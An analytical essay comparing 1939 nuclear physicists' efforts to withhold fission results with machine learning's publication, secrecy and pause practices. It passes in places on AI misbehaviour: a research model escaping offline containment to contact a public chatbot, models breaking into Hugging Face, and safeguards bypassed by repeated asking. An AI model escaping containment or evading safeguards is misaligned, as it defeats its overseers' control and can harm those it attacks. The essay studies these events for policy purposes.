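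They also left people out. Nobody thought to tell the physicists at Berkeley, who had one of the best nuclear laboratories in the world. Alvarez found the story in the *San Francisco Chronicle* while having his hair cut, rushed out before the barber had finished, and telegraphed a physicist in Washington for details. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at Birmingham in England, wrote a paper on the critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He wondered whether to publish it, and went ahead after concluding that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard had spent months on the same question of whether to publish, but he did not know that Peierls was facing it.

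An editor could reach people Szilard's friends had missed. Tate's journal, the *Physical Review*, received almost all American physics papers, so he could learn from the submissions who was working on fission. Nobody had told the Berkeley physicists about the effort to withhold fission papers, and they made a policy of sending him letters and telegrams for publication within about two weeks, while Columbia was asking him to hold its papers back. Breit's committee later relied on editors for the same reason.

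As an American editor, Tate had no such position abroad and could do nothing about what was published there. Joliot published in *Nature*, and in June 1939 Siegfried Flügge of Berlin reviewed the world's fission research in a German journal. Flügge calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and recognised that this would be an exceedingly violent explosion.

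### How united were the physicists?

These physicists differed in standing, and they did not always trust one another or agree about the danger. Szilard had no post, and the French gave little weight to a proposal that seemed to come from him. In 1933 he had taken an early, impractical idea for a chain reaction to Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist. Szilard told Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

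The best-known physicists also disagreed about the bomb. In February 1939 Oppenheimer speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might blow itself up. Szilard thought in March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it. Bohr argued in April that nobody could separate enough uranium-235 without "the entire efforts of a country". When the Physical Society met in Washington at the end of that month, its members seemed to agree that an experiment would not destroy the world, but they disagreed about whether a bomb was feasible. Knowing one another let physicists argue in person, but it didn't settle the question. On the evidence they had, Bohr's doubts were at least as reasonable as Szilard's fears.

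Bohr was not far wrong about the effort, either. Ord estimates that the American programme employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak, and the community was no longer small. White reports that after the war the Army and the American Institute of Physics studied how the country had used about 7,000 of its physicists. Some rival programmes stayed tiny. Ord counts about 100 researchers in Japan, and only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in the Soviet Union in 1943. A few colleagues might have settled things among themselves in early 1939, but that was much less plausible during the wartime project.

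### Machine learning's crowd, and its few large builders

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main conferences in machine learning, drew 1,354 people in 2010 and about 26,400 registrants in 2025, nearly twenty times as many (NeurIPS, 2025). Its main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted just under a quarter of them, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives 30,709 submissions for 2026, 42 per cent more than the year before. The 2026 meeting is spread over three continents, with sites in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

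Other conferences have grown in the same way. Submissions to ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, rose from roughly 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). *Rejoinder* (2026) reports that a third conference, ICML, received 26,600 in 2026, and attributes part of the increase to researchers using AI to work faster. Submission counts therefore exaggerate the growth in people, and one person may also submit many papers (ICLR's new limit for 2027 is 20). Registration is a better guide, and a single conference now draws several times as many people as could have belonged to the American Physical Society in 1939.

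Machine learning has no single editor in Tate's position. In 2025, NeurIPS needed 21,921 technical reviewers, overseen by 1,985 area chairs and 240 senior area chairs. Authors can also post their papers online without approval from any of them. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing the 2026 submissions took 184,000 hours, assuming that a proper review takes two hours. Breit's method of circulating papers by mail for comment would be unworkable for 30,000 papers.

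Reviewers on this scale also disagree with one another. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two independent committees. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Those committees were judging quality. Danger may sometimes be easier to recognise, as it was for Szilard when Turner's paper on plutonium arrived, but most reviewers have far less practice at judging it. NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025. They are its closest equivalent to Breit's subcommittee, and they too would have to reach consistent decisions.

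Only the frontier labs, however, train the largest models. The number of these labs depends on how close to the leading models a developer has to be, but on any reasonable definition it is much closer to the six laboratories that confirmed fission than to the number of people at NeurIPS. The size of the machine learning community is a good reason to doubt that it could keep a dangerous method quiet if a small group can develop and publish it, because thousands of people would have to cooperate. But if the danger appears only when somebody trains a very large model, the community's size is a poor reason to think nobody can act, because a handful of organisations could hold off.

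However, a frontier lab counts as one participant only as far as it can bind its own staff. Its employees can quit, talk or take what they know to a rival. Its managers can make a promise for the whole organisation, but keeping a secret depends on many individual employees.

### What each extra group does to an agreement

Suppose that $n$ groups agree to withhold a result, and that each keeps its word with probability $p$, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is

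$$P(\text{all keep it}) = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.95$, each group is very reliable on its own. The last column below shows how reliable each group would need to be for the larger agreements to do as well as the one with six.

| Groups | Chance that all keep the agreement | Reliability needed to match six groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.7% |

With 14 groups, the agreement is more likely to fail than to hold. The figure of 95 per cent is only an illustration, and it is probably too high for physicists who had never made such a pact. The odds are this poor because one publication is enough to end the secret. An agreement to slow down, or to follow safer procedures, may still do some good even if a few groups ignore it.

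This can happen even when no group is selfish or dishonest. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. They consider several people who all want to do good, each able to take a step alone that would affect everyone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the step goes ahead if even the most optimistic person alone thinks it worthwhile. With more people, the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further from the truth. Joliot's decision partly fits this pattern, because he thought a weapon was remote.

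Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by accepting a majority vote. Fermi did exactly that in March 1939, when Szilard and Teller outvoted him. To see what a vote can gain, take three people who each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a harmful result is safe to publish. If any one of them may publish alone, the chance of a mistake is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14 per cent. If two of the three must agree, it falls to about 0.7 per cent. Under majority rule, moreover, adding more people with independent judgement makes a mistake less likely. A large field suffers from its size because each member can act alone, so a vote that members actually obeyed would remove much of the disadvantage. (Giving one editor the power to block any paper produces the opposite error, in which the most fearful judgement wins and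 harmless work stays out of print.)

The assumption that groups decide independently is the weakest part of the calculation. Groups that read the same news and talk to the same people tend to make the same decision. In the extreme case, they all keep the agreement or all break it, and the chance of success is 95 per cent whether there are six groups or a hundred. The war had some of this effect in 1940, when physicists who had resisted secrecy accepted it at about the same time. Rivalry has the opposite effect, because a group gains more from publishing when everybody else is silent. If failures never coincided, six groups would succeed only 70 per cent of the time, and twenty would always fail.

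Reliability probably also falls as the number of groups rises, so the table is probably too optimistic for large fields. People keep promises more readily to colleagues they know, and nobody wants to be the last to hold back a result that others are about to publish. Even a false report that somebody has already talked may be enough to make people publish. Such a report seems to have influenced Pegram when he decided that Columbia would publish.

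An agreement covers only the groups that somebody thought to ask, but the secret depends on everyone who might have the idea, so $n$ should include all of them. Ord notes that after the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. John Dunning of Columbia had written the idea in his notebook by 26 January, and the next day he recorded that his group would keep the matter "rigorously quiet". Badash and colleagues think it was already impossible to suppress the idea by then, because scientists often make the same discovery at the same time and one person's silence rarely achieves much.

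Finally, the groups are never equally reliable, and the least reliable one matters most. Suppose five laboratories would each keep an agreement with probability 0.99 and a sixth with probability 0.5. The agreement would then hold 48 per cent of the time. Making the first five perfectly reliable would raise that only to 50 per cent, but raising the sixth to 0.95 would bring it to 90 per cent. In the spring of 1939 the least reliable laboratory was Joliot's, and a visit to him from Fermi or Bohr might have done more for secrecy than more promises from people who already agreed.

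## Could machine learning researchers hold back dangerous results?

A pact to withhold results works only if someone can stop the results from spreading. In June 1940, journal editors could do this for nuclear physics, but machine learning researchers can reach their whole field without going through an editor.

Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, on a public server such as arXiv, which a physicist set up in 1991. Moderators there check that a submission looks like research, and it normally appears within days. Many researchers also send the paper to a conference, where reviewers spend months judging it although it is already public. Hagendorff (2019) writes in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that researchers frequently share details of their models, or the complete source code, on sites such as GitHub. If they also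 release the weights, readers can use the model without reproducing the work.

Researchers also take their knowledge of results with them when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies, but researchers who leave will remember which experiments failed. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the language model GPT-2 and helped found Anthropic two years later.

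Researchers can choose how much of their work to publish. Hagendorff ranks eight levels of disclosure: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of the program), a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model, the source code and a ready-made product. The more a researcher shares, the less skill an imitator needs. The order is debatable for the largest models, because source code is of little use without the compute to train a model, whereas the trained model's weights already contain the result of training.

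The physicists had an advantage because a committee could recognise some of the key discoveries and hold them back. Weart gives a partial list of nine discoveries that led to the bomb, and although none was sufficient alone, several were contained in a single paper or a single number. Hagendorff distinguishes such inventions from research in which many small steps gradually produce something dangerous, as happened with deepfakes, the convincing fake videos of real people. Most progress in language models seems to be gradual in this way, so a committee that read the papers one by one might find nothing worth stopping. A finished frontier model is easier to hold back, because a single company has it first and can decide who else gets it.

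### What the frontier labs have stopped publishing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to the AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Stanford University (2025) describes a similar decline on a separate index that scores developers on transparency. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4. But AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first over the same period.

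Companies have also pulled back a little from conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to over 11 per cent in 2020, then fell by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds fewer authors from industry since a peak between 2018 and 2021, though those who remain document their work better. It suggests that companies may now publish code and data that no longer give them a competitive edge. However, paper counts are weak evidence of how much companies disclose about their methods, because they also publish on their own websites. Firms differ in how much they publish, too. According to an article reposted on Roughly Daily, a 2026 preprint found that Chinese firms consistently published more papers than American ones.

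Companies would have commercial reasons for most of this secrecy even if their models were harmless. They often cite competition and safety together, as OpenAI did in March 2023 when it withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4. A company's motives are easier to see once it considers a danger under control. In June 2026 Anthropic opened a powerful model, Claude Fable 5, to the public because it judged its safeguards good enough. Yet *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the model's architecture, size and training methods stayed undisclosed. There is still a safety argument for withholding these details, since a rival could use them to build a similar model without safeguards, but a company would keep them from its rivals anyway.

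Some measures serve both safety and commercial interests. Anthropic tries to detect distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model, and it sends suspicious requests to a weaker model. Anthropic argues that distillation could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards, and preventing it also protects the company's revenue.

Secrecy for profit is a poor basis for the kind of pact Szilard wanted. He wanted the cooperating laboratories to share their withheld papers with one another, whereas a company wants to hide its methods from other laboratories. The company also sells access to the capability those methods produce.

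### How long does a lead last?

Whatever the motive, secrecy at a few labs gains only as much time as everyone else needs to catch up. The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough measure of that time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's own estimates, and Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking skill separately in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

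| Who measured, and when | What they measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the open models were catching up. It used 70 short tasks and also simulated networks. A complete attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the long attack. Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of that range, but the two groups used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

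Benchmarks may also overstate the open models' abilities. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

A developer that withholds a model with a dangerous hacking ability can therefore expect perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar one. That is longer than the two months that withholding Turner's plutonium paper gained on Germany, but much shorter than the nearly three years it gained on the Soviet Union.

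### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage in plausible English. It published a paper on the method and released the weights of a small version, but at first withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It then released those versions in stages, ending with the largest in November.

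OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) shows that the critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software flaws are often kept from the public for only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were, and argued that researchers needed access to guard against misuse.

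OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does not show whether the delay worked, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm. The students' replication is more informative, because OpenAI had withheld the weights but published the method, and the method was enough to reproduce a model that two students could train. A published method would seldom be enough to reproduce a frontier model.

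### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because, in tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Instead, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's abilities and risks, notes that the company's own safety policy did not require the restriction. No law or other rule seems to have required it either, which makes this a fairly pure case of self-censorship, although by a company and not by its scientists.

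By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, as the bottleneck. Even so, the software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the company's announcement on his blog but had no access himself, thought the risks were credible and the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

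On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests that involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or that show signs of distillation, and a weaker model answers those requests instead. Glasswing partners received the same model, under the name Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for a reward had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing the safeguards. AISI, however, had made progress towards one in a brief test.

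Only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for this and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, but outsiders have little means of judging such a change when a company alone decides whether to release its own product.

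Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic suspended access, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the Commerce Department lifted the order, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw the models because its customers could use them but never had copies of the weights.

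Z.ai could not have done the same with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and meanwhile let selected security partners use it in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on one benchmark for finding known flaws, although Epoch AI's broader index still placed it six to seven months behind. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would have no control over how people modified or used them. AISI likewise says that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Safeguards trained into the model can be easy to bypass. When an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, refused some of AISI's hacking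 tasks, the testers mostly overcame this by asking again.

### What remains of the 1940 scheme?

The physicists had a shared process for reviewing papers before publication, dated proof of who made a discovery first, and a list of people who could receive withheld papers. Szilard also proposed compensation. Machine learning has some version of each of these, but nobody has combined them in one system.

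Conference ethics review looks most like Breit's committee. At NeurIPS, reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise on misuse and on matters such as privacy, consent and discrimination. In 2020 the conference began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and a year later it moved the question into a checklist. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but for many papers it accepts a stock sentence saying that no consequence needs highlighting. Such statements may make authors think about misuse, but they can't keep anything secret if the paper is already online as a preprint. A company that never submits its methods to a conference avoids the process. Each frontier lab reviews its own releases. Anthropic gave outside testers, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview, but it made the release decision itself.

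**Dated priority.** A preprint server records the day on which a paper appeared, but only by publishing it. Modern cryptography allows something closer to the 1940 arrangement. A researcher takes the manuscript $m$, adds a long random string $r$, and publishes only

$$c = H(m, r)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the file. When the danger has passed, the researcher reveals $m$ and $r$. Anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that the manuscript existed when $c$ appeared. (The random string prevents people from testing guesses about what the paper contains.) So proof of priority is now cheap and needs no editor. But researchers earn jobs and grants from work that others can read and cite, and the code brings them none of that until they reveal the paper.

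Glasswing is a circulation list with entry requirements and limits on use, but its purpose differs from that of Breit's list. Breit sent withheld papers to people working on the same problem so that research could continue. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would do great damage if someone attacked it, and let them use a model without telling them how to build one.

**Compensation.** Nobody seems to have set up the fund that Szilard suggested, and academic machine learning has no obvious equivalent. Computer security comes closer with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who privately report flaws to them. Anthropic used one to test Fable's safeguards. Frontier labs also pay their researchers well and restrict what they may publish, but they don't pay them specifically for withholding results. A doctoral student who withholds a dangerous result receives no compensation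 and may lose the thesis that depended on it.

Checking papers before publication is the hardest part of the 1940s system to recreate. A few labs could agree to show risky work to a common panel before release, but they would have to trust the panel with commercial secrets. Preprints would be even harder to control. Even if a server held back a flagged paper, its author could post it elsewhere within minutes.

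### Whom does publication help?

Even a workable system for restricting access to results would do harm if it kept knowledge mainly from people who could use it for protection. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, or if they lack the skill or resources to apply it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can use a result but couldn't have obtained it otherwise. A new insight is most useful to experts, code to less skilled people, and model weights to those who can't afford the training.

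On this view, publishing Turner's paper would have taught the Germans little but could have saved Soviet physicists years, if they had noticed it.

How much publication helps defenders also depends on how many people would work on a remedy, whether a good one exists, and what it would cost to put in place. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast two extremes, software flaws and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A programmer who learns of a software flaw can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. But a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing it mostly helps people who want bombs.

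"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) argued that publishing AI research was more likely to be dangerous than disclosing software flaws. It gave the example of criminals who committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The attack worked because people trust familiar voices, a useful habit that nobody can patch. The paper tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

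Events since then have weakened their contrast in two ways. The abilities that led Anthropic and Z.ai to hold back in 2026 concern software, which defenders can patch, so giving defenders early access makes more sense than it did for fake voices. But software has also become less safe to discuss openly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers target users who have not yet installed it.

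A recent breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives defenders of openness a good example. The breach involved OpenAI's models, and Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate it. The safeguards on American frontier models blocked the request, so the company used the open model GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the opposing view of another expert, Papadatos, that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. He seems right about hospitals, since most victims of hacking lack the skilled staff who let Hugging Face put an open model to work at once. Still, the episode shows that safeguards hinder defenders when they don't distinguish them from attackers,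 and vetted access like Glasswing's reduces that problem only for organisations already on the list.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. It left the British mistaken about carbon, and outsiders today have similar trouble checking a lab's claims about a model that few people are allowed to use. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness lets outsiders see some of what labs are doing, which they need to hold the labs to account. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to a model's weights. Experience of secrecy may also have changed some physicists' minds, since Weart notes that Szilard and Teller later argued strongly for open publication. Labs could meet much of this objection by giving auditors private access, provided the auditors could publish unfavourable findings.

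The fact that something can be done is harder to hide. Even without details, an idea may be enough to set someone else to work, a danger Nick Bostrom calls an "idea hazard". Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but announced what it could do, so rivals learned that the ability was within reach. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, though nothing shows that Anthropic's announcement prompted this. Restricting Mythos Preview silently would have revealed less, but it would also have left everyone outside the programme without a warning. The objection is strongest when having the idea is most of the work, as was nearly the case with Turner's paper. Building a frontier model still takes a great deal of compute and engineering after the idea is known.

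Researchers who favour publishing often add that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Fermi and Joliot both reasoned partly this way. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have each researcher ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is sound advice for a conference or a group of labs that can adopt a common rule. But when one researcher acts alone, withholding a result may protect nobody, because someone else will soon publish it. Held's passengers in their locked compartments were in the same position. A researcher in that position can reasonably publish, but still has a reason to press for a rule that others would follow.

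## Who paid for the work, and who controlled it?

A researcher who wants others to follow a rule has to find someone who can impose it, usually whoever pays for the work. In 1944 the state paid for nuclear physics, and in 2026 companies largely pay for machine learning. This common contrast between the fields doesn't hold for 1939, and it leaves out the companies that built the bomb plants.

### Private money and an admiral's advice

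American nuclear physicists of the 1930s relied mainly on university budgets and private philanthropy. Andrew Carnegie's endowment funded the Carnegie Institution, whose group in Washington joined the secrecy pact. In April 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation promised Ernest Lawrence $1.15 million towards a giant cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. That was nearly 200 times the $6,000 the government had provided two months earlier, when it began funding fission research.

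Officials had paid little for the work, and they did not claim much control over it either. Admiral Bowen, who advised the physicists that April to censor themselves, did not belong to the government's uranium committee. Weart describes him as an observer at one of its rare meetings. The government had chosen not to censor the physicists' work, so the Breit committee did it instead.

In France more of the money was public, but Joliot's team also sought patents. In the first days of May 1939, less than two weeks after publishing their count of neutrons per fission, they filed three, two on producing energy and one on explosives, and assigned them to the state's research fund. Kowarski was still testifying about the team's work before an American patent compensation board in 1967. The team was evidently serious about its worry over how to pay for industrial nuclear power, which had been one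 of its reasons against Szilard's pact. But the patents could at best have let France charge for reactors, and would not have stopped a foreign government from building a bomb.

### What the Army bought

Ord dates full American commitment to September 1942, when Groves took charge and the project received a top priority rating. The programme had spent only about $15 million of its $1.8 billion by then. In 1944, the peak year, spending reached about 0.4 per cent of GDP. The whole programme cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

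In June 1944 the Manhattan Project's contractors employed a little over 125,000 people. Several thousand soldiers also worked on the project, which helps explain why other estimates are as high as 130,000. Working conditions were bad and people left quickly, so about half a million people worked on the project at one time or another. Ord reports an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate that perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists.

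His breakdown of the costs shows how little of the money went to physics. Companies or universities operated nearly all of the sites.

| Part of the project | Share of cost | Main operators |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mostly separating uranium-235) | 60% | Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman |
| Hanford (making plutonium) | 20% | DuPont |
| Los Alamos (designing the bombs) | 4% | University of California |
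| Other research and development | 4% | Universities and companies |
| Materials, heavy water, aircraft, overheads | 12% | Various |

Ord counts 8 per cent of the spending as scientific work, made up of Los Alamos and the other research. That share was still nearly $150 million, ten times what the entire programme had cost before September 1942. About two-thirds of all the money went on construction.

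Cost is a poor measure of how much the scientists mattered, though. Ord points out that money could buy more labourers but hardly any more first-rate physicists, and he thinks the plutonium bomb would probably not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Such people could have slowed the project by leaving, but they could not have taken it over or decided what it was for, because they did not own the plants.

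### Contractors and owners

DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it gave up its claim to patents on the work. Critics in the 1930s had accused the company of profiteering from munitions in the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid the same charge. It handed the site over to General Electric in 1946. Companies did much of the work on the bomb, but the government owned the plants and the plutonium, carried the financial risk, and alone decided what to do with the product. DuPont could have turned the job down, but once it accepted, it had no say in where the bombs were dropped.

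The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime arrangement into law. It made the new civilian commission the only legal owner of fissile material in the country, including any made later. The commission also owned the plants that produced such material in quantity, although it could hire companies to run them. Uranium ore could still be privately owned, but once it had been mined, nobody could sell or ship it without a licence. The Act also barred patents on nuclear weapons and extended state control to information through a separate category called Restricted Data.

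Congress loosened these rules in 1954, when the Eisenhower administration wanted a civilian nuclear industry. The new Act let companies build and own reactors under licence, but the commission still owned the fissile material that fuelled them. Private ownership of that material became legal only in 1964, and the state kept control of weapons throughout.

State ownership was practical because fissile material is physical, so a government can count, weigh and lock it up. Owning a model's weights would give a government much less control, since a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Chips and data centres are physical too, so in this respect they are closer to the plutonium plant at Hanford. No American law gives the government comparable ownership of either the weights or the machines that produce them.

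### AI's larger and more private bill

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were on course to spend roughly $650 billion on investment that year, judging by their forecasts and recent spending. That is about 2 per cent of American GDP, five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Ord puts the cost of the bomb at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, or perhaps $40 billion in today's dollars. At their 2026 rate, the four companies would spend that in less than a month.

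The comparison somewhat overstates AI spending. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, much of the computing serves ordinary business customers, and some of the construction is outside the United States. The companies also spread their money over several competing efforts, whereas Groves spent his on one. But even if only half of the $650 billion were for AI, this peacetime spending would still be more than twice as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project was at its peak.

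Very little of this money comes from governments. American federal agencies have recently spent about $3 billion a year on civilian AI research, roughly half of one per cent of what the four companies planned to invest. Military spending is harder to count, and governments also pay as customers and occasionally as shareholders (funds belonging to Gulf states have bought into both OpenAI and Anthropic), but governments are still a minor source of money when all this is included.

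Funding for machine learning moved in the opposite direction to funding for fission research, from mostly public to private. When neural networks were out of fashion, Geoffrey Hinton and others kept working on them in universities, largely on public grants. Companies took over when the method began to work and the computers became expensive. In both fields, control passed to whoever could pay for the facilities, and the researchers had little choice about who that was.

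### Who can order a halt?

Roosevelt or Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with a single order. Nobody can stop all AI development that way, but each company can stop its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version published in April 2025, gives outsiders no vote on the company's safeguards. An internal group of senior staff recommends them, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

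OpenAI used this power twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

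In the announcement, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing bill for the activity it covered. Under the new procedure, the system pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This gives employees on duty the power to stop a run, which Groves would have kept much higher in the hierarchy.

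The procedure failed its next serious test on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI didn't stop the run during those hours, although it had the authority to do so and knew that something was wrong.

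OpenAI then extended the stop to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the internet. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and planned a fresh run. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. By November, a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

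These pauses show that a frontier lab can stop expensive work within days, at its own cost, while its competitors carry on. The physicists of 1939 could not do this as a group, and those at Los Alamos had no authority to. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Axios suggested that OpenAI may be the first frontier lab to slow one of its own models over hacking risk.

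However, both pauses were short and came after a model had already escaped. By September the Hugging Face break-in had also led to a Senate investigation, so OpenAI had commercial and political reasons to be seen acting. The company that ordered each pause also decided when it was safe to resume, and nobody outside could have made it wait longer. On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The proposal is sensible, but a company can relax a requirement it writes for itself.

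### Investors and rivals

Groves had a deadline and a budget to defend but no shareholders. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they disagreed over pausing. A few days before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but a lab that pauses while its main rival continues risks losing customers just as investors are deciding what it is worth.

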